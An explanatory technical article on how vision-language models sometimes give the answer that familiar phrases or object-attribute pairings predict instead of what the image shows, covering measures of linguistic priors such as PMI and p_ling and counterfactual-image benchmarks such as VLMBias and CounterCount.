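# Fixed phrases and familiar word pairings that override the evidence in multimodal models

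## What the failure is and how to recognise it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It sometimes gives the answer that usually goes with the words, even when the image shows something else. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image of women playing soccer with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach". A model may still fill the blank with "volleyball", the game that sentences about beaches usually mention.

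The failure is easy to miss because the usual answer is right most of the time. A model that called every banana yellow would do well on ordinary photographs and go wrong only when the banana was another colour, but those may be the cases where a user needs a correct answer.

### How word associations get into a vision-language model

Most vision-language models have three parts. The vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a grid of numerical vectors, one for each patch of the image. The connector, a much smaller network, converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language backbone, a language model already trained on text, writes the answer.

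Qwen3-VL, an open family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, follows this plan. Its connector compresses each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the previous generation places image vectors next to word vectors in the backbone's input. Qwen3-VL does this too, and it also adds features from three depths of the vision encoder to the backbone's first three layers. In both designs the backbone produces the output, so the word pairings it has learned can affect any answer about an image.

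The backbone learns by predicting the next token of a text. Each training step makes the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After "every cloud has a silver" the next word is almost always "lining", so training keeps raising the probability of that word. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) followed this process through more than 1,400 saved snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The predictions first tracked how common each word was, then how often it followed the word before it, then longer and longer sequences, up to five words, the longest the study counted. Word frequency, sequence frequency and closeness in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words. These are correlations, and the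 models are small by the standards of 2026. In the larger ones, the predictions also moved further away from the shortest sequences. Even so, storing word sequences looks like an ordinary product of next-word training, not a malfunction.

The backbone is also trained on far more text than images. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion tokens of pretraining for the language models on which Qwen3-VL builds. The multimodal stages that follow add about 2.2 trillion, less than a sixteenth as many, and some of those are also text, which the developers include to preserve the model's command of language.

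Not every model follows this order. Starting from a finished language model is the traditional route, but mixing text and images from the beginning has recently gained ground, as Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Fusion*

Training a model on both text and multimodal data from the start does not by itself balance the two. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes a model that is trained this way, with no pretrained vision encoder, yet its training set holds 250 billion text tokens and only 75 billion multimodal ones. Text is also a poor substitute for captions. In experiments on a model with 300 million parameters, Liew and colleagues found that a text token improved caption prediction little more than a hundredth as much as a caption token did. A long text-only phase therefore strengthens word associations while doing little for the link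 between words and pictures. Comparisons between models are needed to establish whether this imbalance causes the failure.

### The terms

A *collocation* is a group of words that occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. For example, the share of sentences containing both "beach" and "volleyball" is much higher than the product of the shares containing each word, which is about what it would be if the words were independent.

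A *fixed phrase* is a collocation with set wording, such as a proverb, a quotation or an idiom. For example, "Every cloud has a silver lining" is no longer the proverb if "silver" is changed to "grey". An *idiom*, in the narrow sense, is a fixed phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words, like "kick the bucket". Usage varies, and *Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) also counts proverbs, sayings and slang as idioms.

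Because the wording of a fixed phrase is set, a tester can check whether a model has memorised it by removing the last word and seeing whether the model supplies it. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, proposed idioms as inputs that trigger the recall of memorised text, and Kim and colleagues applied the last-word test in six languages. Four models completed between 67% and 80% of the phrases in English, but only 26% to 37% in Korean. The test was more lenient for models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, so the ranking of the models means little, but all four show the gap between the two languages. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model has memorised a proverb just because people know it.

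A *stereotyped pairing* links an object to the attribute people usually ascribe to it, such as banana and yellow. The wording can vary. Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024) built part of the benchmark in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* by searching YouTube for videos that break such pairings, including videos of black bananas.

The *linguistic prior* is a model's preference for an answer when it is given only the words. For the beach caption, the prior favours "volleyball" if the model prefers that word when it sees the caption without the picture. The *familiar answer* is the one that the phrase or pairing predicts, which is wrong in the test item. The prior usually favours the familiar answer, but a model that never memorised a proverb has no strong prior for its ending, however familiar that ending is to people.

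A *counterfactual image* is one made or edited to contradict the familiar answer. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, recoloured objects in photographs to produce purple bananas and green stop signs. The matching *factual image* shows a yellow banana, so the familiar answer is correct. *In-context evidence* is text, instructions or examples in the prompt that contradict the familiar answer, as in Memo Trap, a text-only test where the instruction is to end a well-known saying with an unusual word.

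### Four conditions

With these terms, a working definition is possible. A familiar phrase or pairing has overridden the evidence when all of the following hold:

1. The words favour one answer, which the model prefers when it has the text alone.
2. The image or the in-context evidence supports a different answer.
3. That evidence is legible to the model, so that it can report the decisive detail when a question asks for it directly.
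4. Given the words and the evidence together, the model still gives the answer that the words favour.

Fang and colleagues use a looser criterion. They call a case biased when a model completes the caption wrongly from the text alone and keeps that wrong answer after receiving the image. They separately test whether the models can read the image, by asking whether it shows soccer and whether the women are the ones playing. Their models failed some of these questions in the biased cases, so keeping a wrong answer after receiving the image is not enough to show an override.

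The beach picture also shows men playing volleyball, so the wrong answer could come from the picture as well as the sentence. A model might have recognised the game but attributed it to the wrong people. An image with no volleyball in it would rule out that explanation.

**Blurred images.** Leng and colleagues used a video of finger skateboarding, in which the shoes are on someone's fingers, and asked a model "Did you see shoes worn on feet?" The more they blurred the video, the more probable the wrong answer "yes" became. They interpret this as growing reliance on language, which seems to describe the result correctly. But a model that cannot make out the picture and has to answer yes or no should go with what is usual, which is that shoes are worn on feet. A "yes" may therefore be an override of the evidence when the video is sharp, but it is a guess when the video is blurred beyond recognition.

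There is no sharp line between the two. Xie and Alanwar faded the colour in their photographs in steps and asked six models about "the banana inside the box" or, for comparison, "the object inside the box". On clean images, the models usually followed the image, reporting the altered colour 64% to 79% of the time. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. In five of the models, this was a relative drop of 6% to 12% from the neutral question, and it grew to between 10% and 36% by the fourth step of fading. The sixth model did not follow this pattern. A legibility check therefore has to use the same image quality as the test.

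A model can also give a wrong answer because it miscounts. Suppose an edited photograph shows a dog with five legs and a model answers "seven". The model has miscounted, since the word "dog" is not associated with seven legs. The *bias rate* therefore counts only familiar answers, as a share of all responses to counterfactual items. An answer of "four" is harder to interpret, because four is both the usual number of legs and only one away from the true count. Testing the model on objects with five parts and no usual number of parts would help, since a model that often reports four for those as well probably has trouble counting.

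**Written labels.** *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" placed over it. The researchers suppressed step-by-step reasoning and gave the models the instruction "Name the animal you see". Six answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, in both English and Chinese. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "Cat" 12 times in English and never in Chinese.

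This striking result does not meet the first condition, because the models followed a written label. The prompt "Name the animal you see" does not favour dogs over cats, and no stock phrase links a drawing of a cat to the word "dog". The item is also somewhat ambiguous, since the label is part of the picture, and Zheng and colleagues caution that a sparse line drawing may carry less weight than a photograph would.

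Xie and Alanwar found similar copying in a task with no familiar answer. The models had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line from an image and a sentence that disagreed slightly. The sentence gave a range, and between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly its midpoint. Relying on text in the prompt can produce errors that resemble an override by a familiar phrase, so a test that puts text into an image has to distinguish the two.

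### Earlier work on visual question answering

The problem predates current multimodal models. Visual question answering systems of the 2010s learned from collections of photographs, questions and answers, and many of the questions had a predictable answer. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that in the widely used VQA dataset, "tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already described a remedy for yes-or-no questions, in which workers changed a clip-art scene until the answer flipped. Goyal and colleagues adapted this to photographs by having workers search 24 similar images for one that gave the same question a different answer. Workers found no such image for 22% of the questions, including one that required a banana that was not yellow. The strongest system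 in the comparison scored 60% on the original data and 54% on the rebalanced set. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) then rearranged the data so that the usual answer to each type of question differed between training and test. The same system, retrained on the new split, fell from 60% to 36%. Rearranging the question-and-answer pairs was enough to expose these systems' habits because they had learned them from those pairs. A present-day backbone learns its associations from trillions of tokens of general text, which a test designer cannot rearrange.

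## Measuring how strongly the words alone predict an answer

To show that familiar wording overrode the evidence, a tester first has to know which answer the words favour and by how much. The tester can either count how often the words occur together in a large body of text, or give the model the question without the image and read the probabilities of its possible answers.

### Counting words in a corpus

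The standard count-based measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, applied to associations between words. It puts a number on the strength of a collocation:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

In an invented collection of one million captions, "beach" occurs in 10,000, "volleyball" in 2,000, and both words in 800. If the words were independent, about 20 captions would contain both. The actual number is 40 times as large, so the PMI is log₂ 40, or about 5.3. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative value means that the words appear together less often than they would by chance.

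PMI overrates rare words. Suppose a misspelling occurs once in the collection, in a caption about a beach. Its PMI with "beach" is 6.6, higher than that of "volleyball", even though it is based on a single caption. Requiring a minimum frequency for each word removes most such cases.

PMI is also the same in both directions, while a question supplies some words and asks for another. In the invented collection, 8% of the captions with "beach" mention volleyball, but 40% of the captions with "volleyball" mention a beach. These conditional probabilities show more directly than PMI how predictable an answer is. *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used them along with raw frequencies to choose test images from a large set of annotated photographs. For objects that usually appear with a particular companion, it selected pictures that showed the object with a rare companion and without the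 usual one.

PMI ignores word order, which matters in a fixed phrase. It is more useful to count how often "lining" follows "every cloud has a silver".

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested whether PMI predicts a model's errors. They calculated PMI from the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web images, for pairs of the 21,718 words that occurred more than 10,000 times. Some pairs never share a caption, which would make the logarithm undefined, so Qu and Xie added a constant to the counts. They then generated 200,000 images of paired concepts and tested whether CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, could name one object in each. CLIP was right 14 percentage points more often on the 5% of images whose concepts had the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest.

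The pattern also held for LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses CLIP as its vision encoder. On open-ended questions about photographs, the gap between the highest and lowest PMI was 15 points, and 13 points for a version whose encoder OpenAI had trained on undisclosed data. Counts from a public corpus may therefore be a fair substitute when a developer doesn't disclose the training data.

These gaps do not measure overrides, because some of LLaVA's errors probably come from poorer recognition of unusual pairs. CLIP also did worse on those pairs, and it has no language backbone. Qu and Xie also report that LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in a question had a high PMI, and they interpret this as a tendency to say "yes" whatever the image shows. But "yes" was the correct answer to those questions, so better recognition of common pairs would produce the same rise. Testing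 questions whose correct answer is "no" would separate the two explanations.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues used a simpler measure, the co-occurrence score, in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) to study captions that mention objects missing from the image. For each pair of objects, they divided the number of descriptions that mention both by the sum of the numbers that mention each. A caption's score is the sum of these ratios over all pairs of a missing object and another object in the caption.

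Beach and volleyball would score 800 / 12,000, or about 0.07. Two unrelated words that each occur in half of the million captions would appear together in 250,000 of them and score 0.25. The score is therefore biased towards common words. PMI avoids this by dividing by the frequency expected by chance.

Zhou and colleagues found higher scores for captions with invented objects than for captions without them. Read literally, though, the formula gives zero to any caption without an invented object, so some of this difference comes from the formula itself. When they later wrote training examples, they asked GPT-3.5 for objects likely to appear together instead of counting co-occurrences, because the counts in any one dataset may be skewed.

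### What writers leave unsaid

Corpus counts have a deeper problem. They record what people write, and people seldom write what everyone already knows. This is called *reporting bias*.

Bananas are the standard example of how word counts can mislead. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google Books. A tester who relied on that count would wrongly take green as the familiar answer and use yellow bananas as the counterfactual images.

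Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 everyday objects has each of 11 colours. The crowdworkers rated 198 of the objects, such as carrots and spinach, as having one typical colour. The colour word that most often preceded the object's name matched the crowdworkers' top choice for only 44% of these objects in Google Books and 25% in Wikipedia. Writers also mentioned colour less often when it was predictable. In Google Books, a colour word came before about 6% of mentions of single-colour objects, compared with 20% for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts and cars.

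Numbers are even harder to find in captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched the captions of LAION-2B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, for words that suggest counting and found them in about 8.8%. After checking 100 of the matches by hand, they estimated that only 1.7% of captions counted something visible in the image, about a fifth of what the search found. Hardly anyone would mention in a caption that a dog has four legs, so captions are a poor guide to how strongly a model associates dogs with that number.

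Kamath and colleagues are less worried about colour because a vision-language model can learn what yellow looks like from other objects, and so can recognise a yellow banana even if the phrase is rare. Their argument covers recognition, but not which colour the model would name without a picture.

A language model need not share the bias found in counts of two- and three-word sequences. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that RoBERTa, a small language model, shared this bias, ranking "green" first for bananas. But the largest models they tested, when given five examples, named the typical colour for more than 80% of the single-colour objects, compared with 44% for the counts. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models may draw on longer passages or on how writers use words like "most", neither of which the counts capture.

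Counts are still useful for finding candidate pairings, especially when the model's probabilities are unavailable, but they cannot show that a particular model is more likely to give the familiar answer.

### Querying the model without the image

A tester can measure the linguistic prior by giving the model only the words of the question and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. Liu and colleagues, for example, gave models the text "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of 11 colour words. These probabilities reflect all of the model's training, including text that outsiders can't count.

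The result also depends on the wording. With the sentence above, the largest GPT-3 model gave the most typical colour for 55.5% of all 521 objects. Removing "most" lowered the figure to 46.3%, and replacing it with "some" lowered it to 27.3%. Part of that drop is reasonable, because "some bananas" is a different claim from "most bananas". But a sentence with nearly the same meaning, beginning "It is common sense that", raised the figure to 62.2%.

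RoBERTa's score depended far more on the wording. It scored 37.6% when Paik and colleagues picked the best of ten wordings separately for each object, but 7.3% when Liu and colleagues used one fixed wording, which is below the 9% expected from guessing among 11 colours. Picking the best wording for each object shows what a model can produce under favourable conditions, but not which answer it is most likely to give to the test question.

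The text-only query should therefore use the same words as the question that will accompany the image. Repeating the query with a few paraphrases will show whether the preference is stable. A question about a picture normally asks about "this banana", and the prior for that is not quite the same as the prior for "most bananas".

**The missing image.** There are several ways to take the image away, and they can give different results:

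- Leaving it out altogether is the simplest, but a question about "the picture" then makes little sense, and a chat model may reply that it cannot see one.
- A blank image keeps the format of the prompt, but it is still an image. A plain grey square could make "grey" a more likely answer to a question about colour.
- Querying the original language backbone avoids both problems, but multimodal training usually changes the backbone, so its earlier preferences may no longer hold.

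The first option is closest to the definition of the linguistic prior. A published score means little unless the tester says how the image was removed.

### The p_ling score

Fang and colleagues turn the text-only query into a single number and relate it to the errors models make when they have the image. Their material comes from *World-to-Words* (Ma, Pan and Chai, 2023), which takes photo captions and blanks out one noun or adjective at a time, always within a phrase that refers to something visible. The remaining words are often enough to predict the missing one. In a test with 60 target words, RoBERTa filled in 38% of the blanks correctly without any image.

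The score compares the model's text-only answer with the correct one:

p_ling = P(text-only answer) / [P(text-only answer) + P(correct answer)]

Suppose a model that isn't shown the beach picture gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" a probability of 0.05. The score is 0.60 / 0.65, or about 0.92. If the text-only answer is already correct, the two probabilities are the same and the score is 0.5.

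The score measures how probable one word is relative to another, but not how probable either is on its own. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.005 would also give 0.92, even though the model would then assign most of the probability to other words. A high score can also mean that the correct word is unusual in that sentence, even if no single wrong answer is especially familiar.

Near the top of the scale, scores barely differ even when the probability ratios differ greatly. A score of 0.99 means the wrong word is 99 times as probable as the correct one, while 0.9999 means it is 9,999 times as probable. The logarithm of the ratio would show this difference clearly, and it seems the better choice for ranking items by the strength of the prior.

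Fang and colleagues add a second measure, cross-modal coverage, which is the share of relevant visual details that the caption already states. A language model first lists what the image shows. Human annotators then select the details that bear on the missing word, add any that the list lacks, and mark those that the caption mentions. In one example, the relevant details were a woman, a baby, the woman holding the baby, a white signed surface and a marker. The caption mentioned four of the five, so its coverage was 0.8.

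### How the score relates to errors

Fang and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 2,839 captions. Human reviewers accepted any word that suited both the caption and the image. A logistic regression then related each model's correctness to the two measures.

Higher coverage was associated with more correct answers in four of the five models, with coefficients from 1.08 to 2.21. The coefficient for the fifth, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, was 0.08 and not statistically significant. A stronger prior was associated with fewer correct answers in all five, with coefficients from −1.61 to −3.71. If p_ling entered the regression on its original scale, a rise from 0.5 to 1 would cut the odds of a correct answer to about 45% of their previous value in the model with the weakest effect and 16% in the model with the strongest.

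These effects are large, but overrides don't fully explain them. The number of captions is the same for every model, so the regression probably includes captions that a model could complete correctly from the words alone. These captions all score 0.5 and are easy. Some of the association may reflect models doing better when the caption reveals the answer.

**The four stages.** To find out where the errors arise, Fang and colleagues split the task into four stages. The first three use yes-or-no questions about the image. For the beach picture they are:

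1. *Visual evidence:* Is soccer being played?
2. *Visual relationships:* Are the women playing soccer, and are the men playing volleyball?
3. *Misleading cues:* Are the women playing volleyball, and are the men playing soccer?

The fourth stage is the original task of completing the caption.

The researchers compared the cases in which a model kept its wrong text-only answer with those in which it corrected it. Averaged over four models, performance was lower in the kept cases by 9.8 percentage points at the first stage, 10.7 at the second and 33.7 at the third. The models rejected the misleading descriptions in 16% to 30% of the kept cases, compared with 53% to 61% of the corrected ones.

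Fang and colleagues conclude that excluding misleading cues is a critical stage, but the design allows another explanation. The correct answer is always "yes" at the first two stages and always "no" at the third, so a model that tends to say "yes" would do well on the first two and badly on the third even if it recognized image content equally well throughout. "Are the women playing volleyball?" also repeats the familiar pairing, which could encourage a wrong "yes". The third stage may therefore measure some of the language effect that it is meant to rule out. Mixing questions with "yes" and "no" answers at every stage would help.

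A model comes closest to a true override when it passes all three checks, answering every question about the image correctly, but still completes the caption wrongly. This was uncommon. The table shows the regression coefficients for all captions, followed by the accuracy of completions after a model had passed the checks.

| Model | Coverage coefficient | Prior coefficient | Accuracy, p_ling below 0.99 | Accuracy, p_ling 0.99 or higher | Drop in points |
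|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.409 | −1.740 | 98.3% of 58 | 95.6% of 135 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.209 | −1.910 | 94.1% of 185 | 92.3% of 750 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.080 | −1.609 | 95.7% of 69 | 91.8% of 146 | 3.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 1.165 | −3.012 | 97.7% of 43 | 89.9% of 99 | 7.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 1.082 | −3.713 | 92.6% of 54 | 90.5% of 116 | 2.1 |

When the score was 0.99 or higher, meaning the words favoured a wrong answer by at least 99 to 1, accuracy fell by only 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The models still followed the image at least about nine times out of ten. LLaVA-OneVision 4B had the largest drop, from one error in 43 cases to ten in 99. None of the five drops is big enough on its own to rule out chance, although accuracy fell in all five comparisons.

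These figures could understate the effect. If familiar pairings cause some failures at the third stage, requiring a pass there excludes cases in which language misled the model. The figures could also overstate the effect for current systems, since the models tested are small and Fang and colleagues expect the failure to be harder to find in stronger ones.

An experiment that changes the prior is better evidence than a correlation. Fang and colleagues used language models to suggest rewordings of captions and built 100 caption pairs for each of the five models. They kept only rewordings that lowered the score without changing coverage or the answers to the three checks.

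In one pair, a girl smells a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to her ____". The researchers changed this to "holding in front of her ____". The score for "nose" fell from 0.9981 to 0.1481, so "nose" went from about 525 times as likely as the correct word to about a sixth as likely. The model's answer with the image changed from "nose" to "face".

In a caption about a man holding something at the dinner table, moving "at the dinner table" to the front changed the model's answer from "corn" to "baby", which was correct. The score for "corn" from the words alone fell from 0.9963 to 0.8846, so the prior still favoured "corn" by almost eight to one.

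Some of the other pairs are less convincing. One caption describes "a lone red, __, and black race car", and the model filled the blank with "Porsche". In the new version, the car "is red, __, and black", which makes it clear that the missing word is a colour, so the rewording removes an ambiguity as well as weakening an association. Even the mushroom example is mild, since a mushroom that a girl is smelling could well be near her nose.

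There is also some doubt about which model produced the published scores. The ten examples are labeled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only language model, but the list of tested models has Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The label may be a mistake, because a text-only model could not have passed the checks on the image. If the scores did come from the text-only model, they measure the preferences of a different model from the one that gave the answers.

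Fang and colleagues present the pairs as proof that a weaker prior can change the answer, not as an estimate of how often it does. They acknowledge that rewording changes more than the prior. A useful control would be to reword captions without changing the score and count how often the answer still changes.

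## Making images that contradict a familiar object and attribute

Fang and colleagues used existing photographs, so each item relied on a contradiction already present in a picture and its caption. Testers who make their own images can choose the contradiction. Three recent test sets do this with counts, such as the number of legs on a dog, because a count has one correct answer that anyone can check. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced VLMBias, a set of 1,392 images in seven domains. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) paired 554 counterfactual images with factual ones. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) included 163 counterfactual images in a wider test of counting.

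### The procedure

The three studies differ in their details, but a tester can combine them into one procedure:

1. Choose a subject with one well-known attribute, such as a dog and its four legs.
2. Confirm that the model under test knows the usual attribute.
3. Change that attribute and leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. Have people check that the change is visible and that only one answer is correct.
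5. Keep the unchanged picture as the factual image, and ask the same question about both.

To find subjects, Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini, an OpenAI model, for 100 well-known animals with legs long enough to see. Deng and colleagues wrote their own list, with entries such as "spider, legs, eight". Alzahrani and colleagues had the widest range, with 379 subjects and 228 kinds of attribute in 17 categories, from the sleeves of a T-shirt to the single peak of Mount Fuji.

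The change should not turn the subject into something else. A dog given a fifth leg, for example, is still a dog. Vo and colleagues criticize ViLP, an earlier test set, on this point. One of its pictures shows a horse with humps, and the accompanying question is which animal in the image stores fat in its humps. A horse with humps is arguably no longer a horse, so the correct answer is open to dispute.

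To confirm that the models knew the subjects, Vo and colleagues showed them 66 unmodified images and asked them to name the subject and count the attribute. All five models answered every question correctly. However, they could have done this without knowing the usual counts beforehand, since a model can get a puma's four legs right by counting them. Asking how many legs a puma has, without any image, would show whether a model already knew the count.

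CounterCount uses factual images as the check. The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on them, but only 66% on those of currency symbols. If a model gets the factual image wrong, its answer to the counterfactual image is little evidence of how strongly the familiar answer influences it. It seems best to leave such pairs out of that model's score or report them separately.

Factual images cannot replace counterfactual ones, however. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest factual accuracy of the 16 models, 96.9%, but scored below average on the counterfactual images, at 47.5%. The HoloCount subset contains no factual images, so a low score there could come from poor counting as well as from a strong prior.

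### Generating, editing and drawing

Deng and colleagues generated each image from a written description. They chose a count that typically differed from the usual number by one to three, then asked a Gemini image model for a photorealistic picture with every part in view. They kept only the pictures in which the count was clear.

Image generators also have priors about familiar objects. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with a five-ring logo, it often drew the usual four rings. A tester who took the correct answer from the prompt would then mark a correct answer of "four" wrong. Testers therefore have to take the correct answer from the finished picture.

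Vo and colleagues avoided the problem by having GPT-4o generate only the altered logo, which they then pasted onto a picture of the car by hand. Discarding failed pictures is simpler, but it limits the test to contradictions that a generator can draw, and those may be the more obvious ones.

Editing starts from a factual image, so producing both a factual and an altered version takes little extra work. For the animals in VLMBias, the researchers first had Gemini 2.0 Flash generate a side view of each animal walking in a natural setting. They then told it to add one leg in the middle of the body, made four attempts per animal and kept the best acceptable result. This left 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five.

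Alzahrani and colleagues also used one model, Google's Nano-Banana, to make both images of each pair. They instructed it to preserve the viewpoint, lighting, background and identity of the subject, and regenerated any pair that failed inspection. Several edits can share one factual image, so the 554 pairs contain 1,003 distinct images instead of 1,108.

An editing model redraws the picture, so it may alter more than the tester asked for. Changing a colour is safer than changing a count, because the shapes can stay as they are. Xie and Alanwar, for example, recoloured bananas and stop signs.

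Drawing images with code avoids both problems. A script can draw an American flag with exactly 14 stripes, and the factual image differs only by one stripe. Vo and colleagues used code for five of their seven domains. But code suits flags and boards better than dogs, and flags and boards often involve large numbers. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction. None of the five models ever counted the lines on an altered board correctly, but telling 18 or 20 lines from 19 is hard even without a familiar answer to interfere.

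A model might also find images easier or harder to read when the generator comes from its own family. Vo and colleagues checked for this and found no substantial advantage. Their animal results support that finding, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got none of the Gemini-made pictures right. The logo results are less clear. OpenAI's three models counted correctly on 7.6% to 9.3% of the logos that GPT-4o had made, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these scores are very low, and scores are also low for flags and boards, which no image generator drew. The choice of generator may shift a comparison between models, but it does not explain why the models fail.

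### Whether people can see the change

An image that confuses people is a poor test of a model. All three groups of researchers inspected their generated images by hand, and two also measured how well other people did on the images.

Vo and colleagues showed 78 participants ten animal pictures each, half of them counterfactual. Participants saw the pictures for a fixed time and then chose from several answers.

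| Viewing time | Participants | Correct on counterfactual images | Correct on factual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 18 | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| 0.5 seconds | 16 | 70.0% | 98.8% |
| 1 second | 28 | 82.9% | 97.9% |
| 2 seconds | 16 | 93.8% | 100.0% |

In their conclusion, the researchers give the human range as about 45% to 96%, slightly wider than in these detailed results. They also describe it as performance on the benchmark, although the participants saw only animals. The study therefore provides no human baseline for the other domains, including chess, where nobody could reliably count 31 pieces in two seconds.

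For the animals, though, the result is convincing. People who had only a fifth of a second missed the extra leg and gave the familiar answer in 34% of cases, but with two seconds they almost never did.

The human scores in CounterCount are higher, at 98.9% on factual and 97.5% on counterfactual images, but the conditions were more favourable. Alzahrani and colleagues used 25 annotators per image and scored the majority answer, which hides individual mistakes. The annotators could view each image for up to 25 seconds. They had also passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were counterfactual, so they knew unusual counts might appear.

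These figures are therefore better evidence about the images than about how an unprepared person would do. A score of 97.5% means the majority was wrong on about 14 of the 554 counterfactual images. Some of those may be ambiguous, and a careful tester would recheck or drop them.

Deng and colleagues do not report human accuracy for their subset. Their annotators checked that each count was unambiguous, but this does not show how far the models fall below human accuracy.

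### VLMBias by domain

Vo and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from the first half of 2025. They later added GPT-5 and Grok 4, also from 2025. The 1,392 images consist of 464 distinct pictures, each at three sizes. The percentages are the share of correct answers.

| Domain | What the researchers changed | Images | Mean of five models | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
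|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Added one leg | 273 | 2.12% | 4.76% | 2.56% |
| Logos | Altered the logos of three car and two shoe brands, for example with a fourth Adidas stripe | 207 | 6.13% | 14.95% | 7.84% |
| Flags | Added or removed one star or stripe | 120 | 9.25% | 25.83% | 9.58% |
| Chess pieces | Removed or replaced one piece in the starting position of chess or xiangqi (Chinese chess) | 144 | 26.25% | 84.72% | 34.72% |
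| Game boards | Added or removed one row or column | 84 | 2.26% | 18.15% | 8.93% |
| Optical illusions | Altered half of the images so that the textbook answer is wrong | 396 | 50.87% | 48.48% | 51.39% |
| Patterned grids | Made one cell break the pattern of the others | 168 | 22.44% | 18.15% | 8.93% |
| Mean of the domains | | 1,392 | 17.05% | 30.72% | 17.71% |

The study's best-known result is the contrast between 100% on unmodified images and 17.05% on counterfactual ones. However, the 17.05% is an average over seven domains, two of which don't fit that description.

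The illusion score combines altered and unaltered images. The five models were right on 23.74% of the altered ones, and using that figure would lower the overall mean to about 13%. The 100% comes from the preliminary check, in which the models only had to name each illusion and give the question and answer that usually go with it. But when they judged the unaltered illusions in the main test, they were right 78% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right only 43% of the time.

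The patterned grids test something different, because Vo and colleagues invented the patterns and no model can have learned from text how many circles a given cell should hold. A model that gives the wrong number may be extending the pattern in the surrounding cells rather than recalling a familiar pairing.

Without these two domains, the five models' mean is about 9%. This number is more relevant to a tester interested in familiar objects and their attributes, and it makes the result stronger. Most errors were also of the expected kind. On the animals, 94% of all answers gave the usual number of legs.

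Some of the remaining variation probably has more to do with how hard the details are to see than with priors. The models were right on 17.57% of the shoe logos but only 0.44% of the car logos, and Vo and colleagues point out that the emblem on a car takes up much less of the picture. The models also did better on flag stars (11.79%) than on flag stripes (4.52%), which touch one another.

Among the newer models, Grok 4 did no better than o3 or o4-mini. GPT-5 was clearly ahead, but more than half of its lead over o4-mini, the best of the original five, came from the chess pieces, and it still got fewer than one in twenty of the animals right. Its score for game boards may also be a mistake, because it is identical to the score for grids, and 18.15% doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of the 168 that the boards require. If the true score is lower, correcting it would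 reduce GPT-5's mean by at most 2.6 points.

### Scores from 2026

Alzahrani and colleagues first posted CounterCount in May 2026, but the scores here come from a revision with models available by mid-September. They tested 14 open models and two closed ones, with reasoning turned off, and gave four possible answers for each question. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on factual images to 49.5% on counterfactual ones. Every model did worse on the counterfactual images, and in 77% of the errors there, the model chose the familiar count.

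Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had the highest score stated as a number, 64.6%. Qwen3.8 27B followed with 62.1%. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored 47.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in July, also finished behind the best open models. These models are recent but are not their developers' largest, and reasoning would probably have raised their scores a little.

Accuracy varied widely by subject. It was 82% for houses and other buildings, 78% for both food and flags, 29% for mythical creatures and 20% for bugs. Accuracy may be low for bugs partly because they have many legs. On counterfactual images, it fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more.
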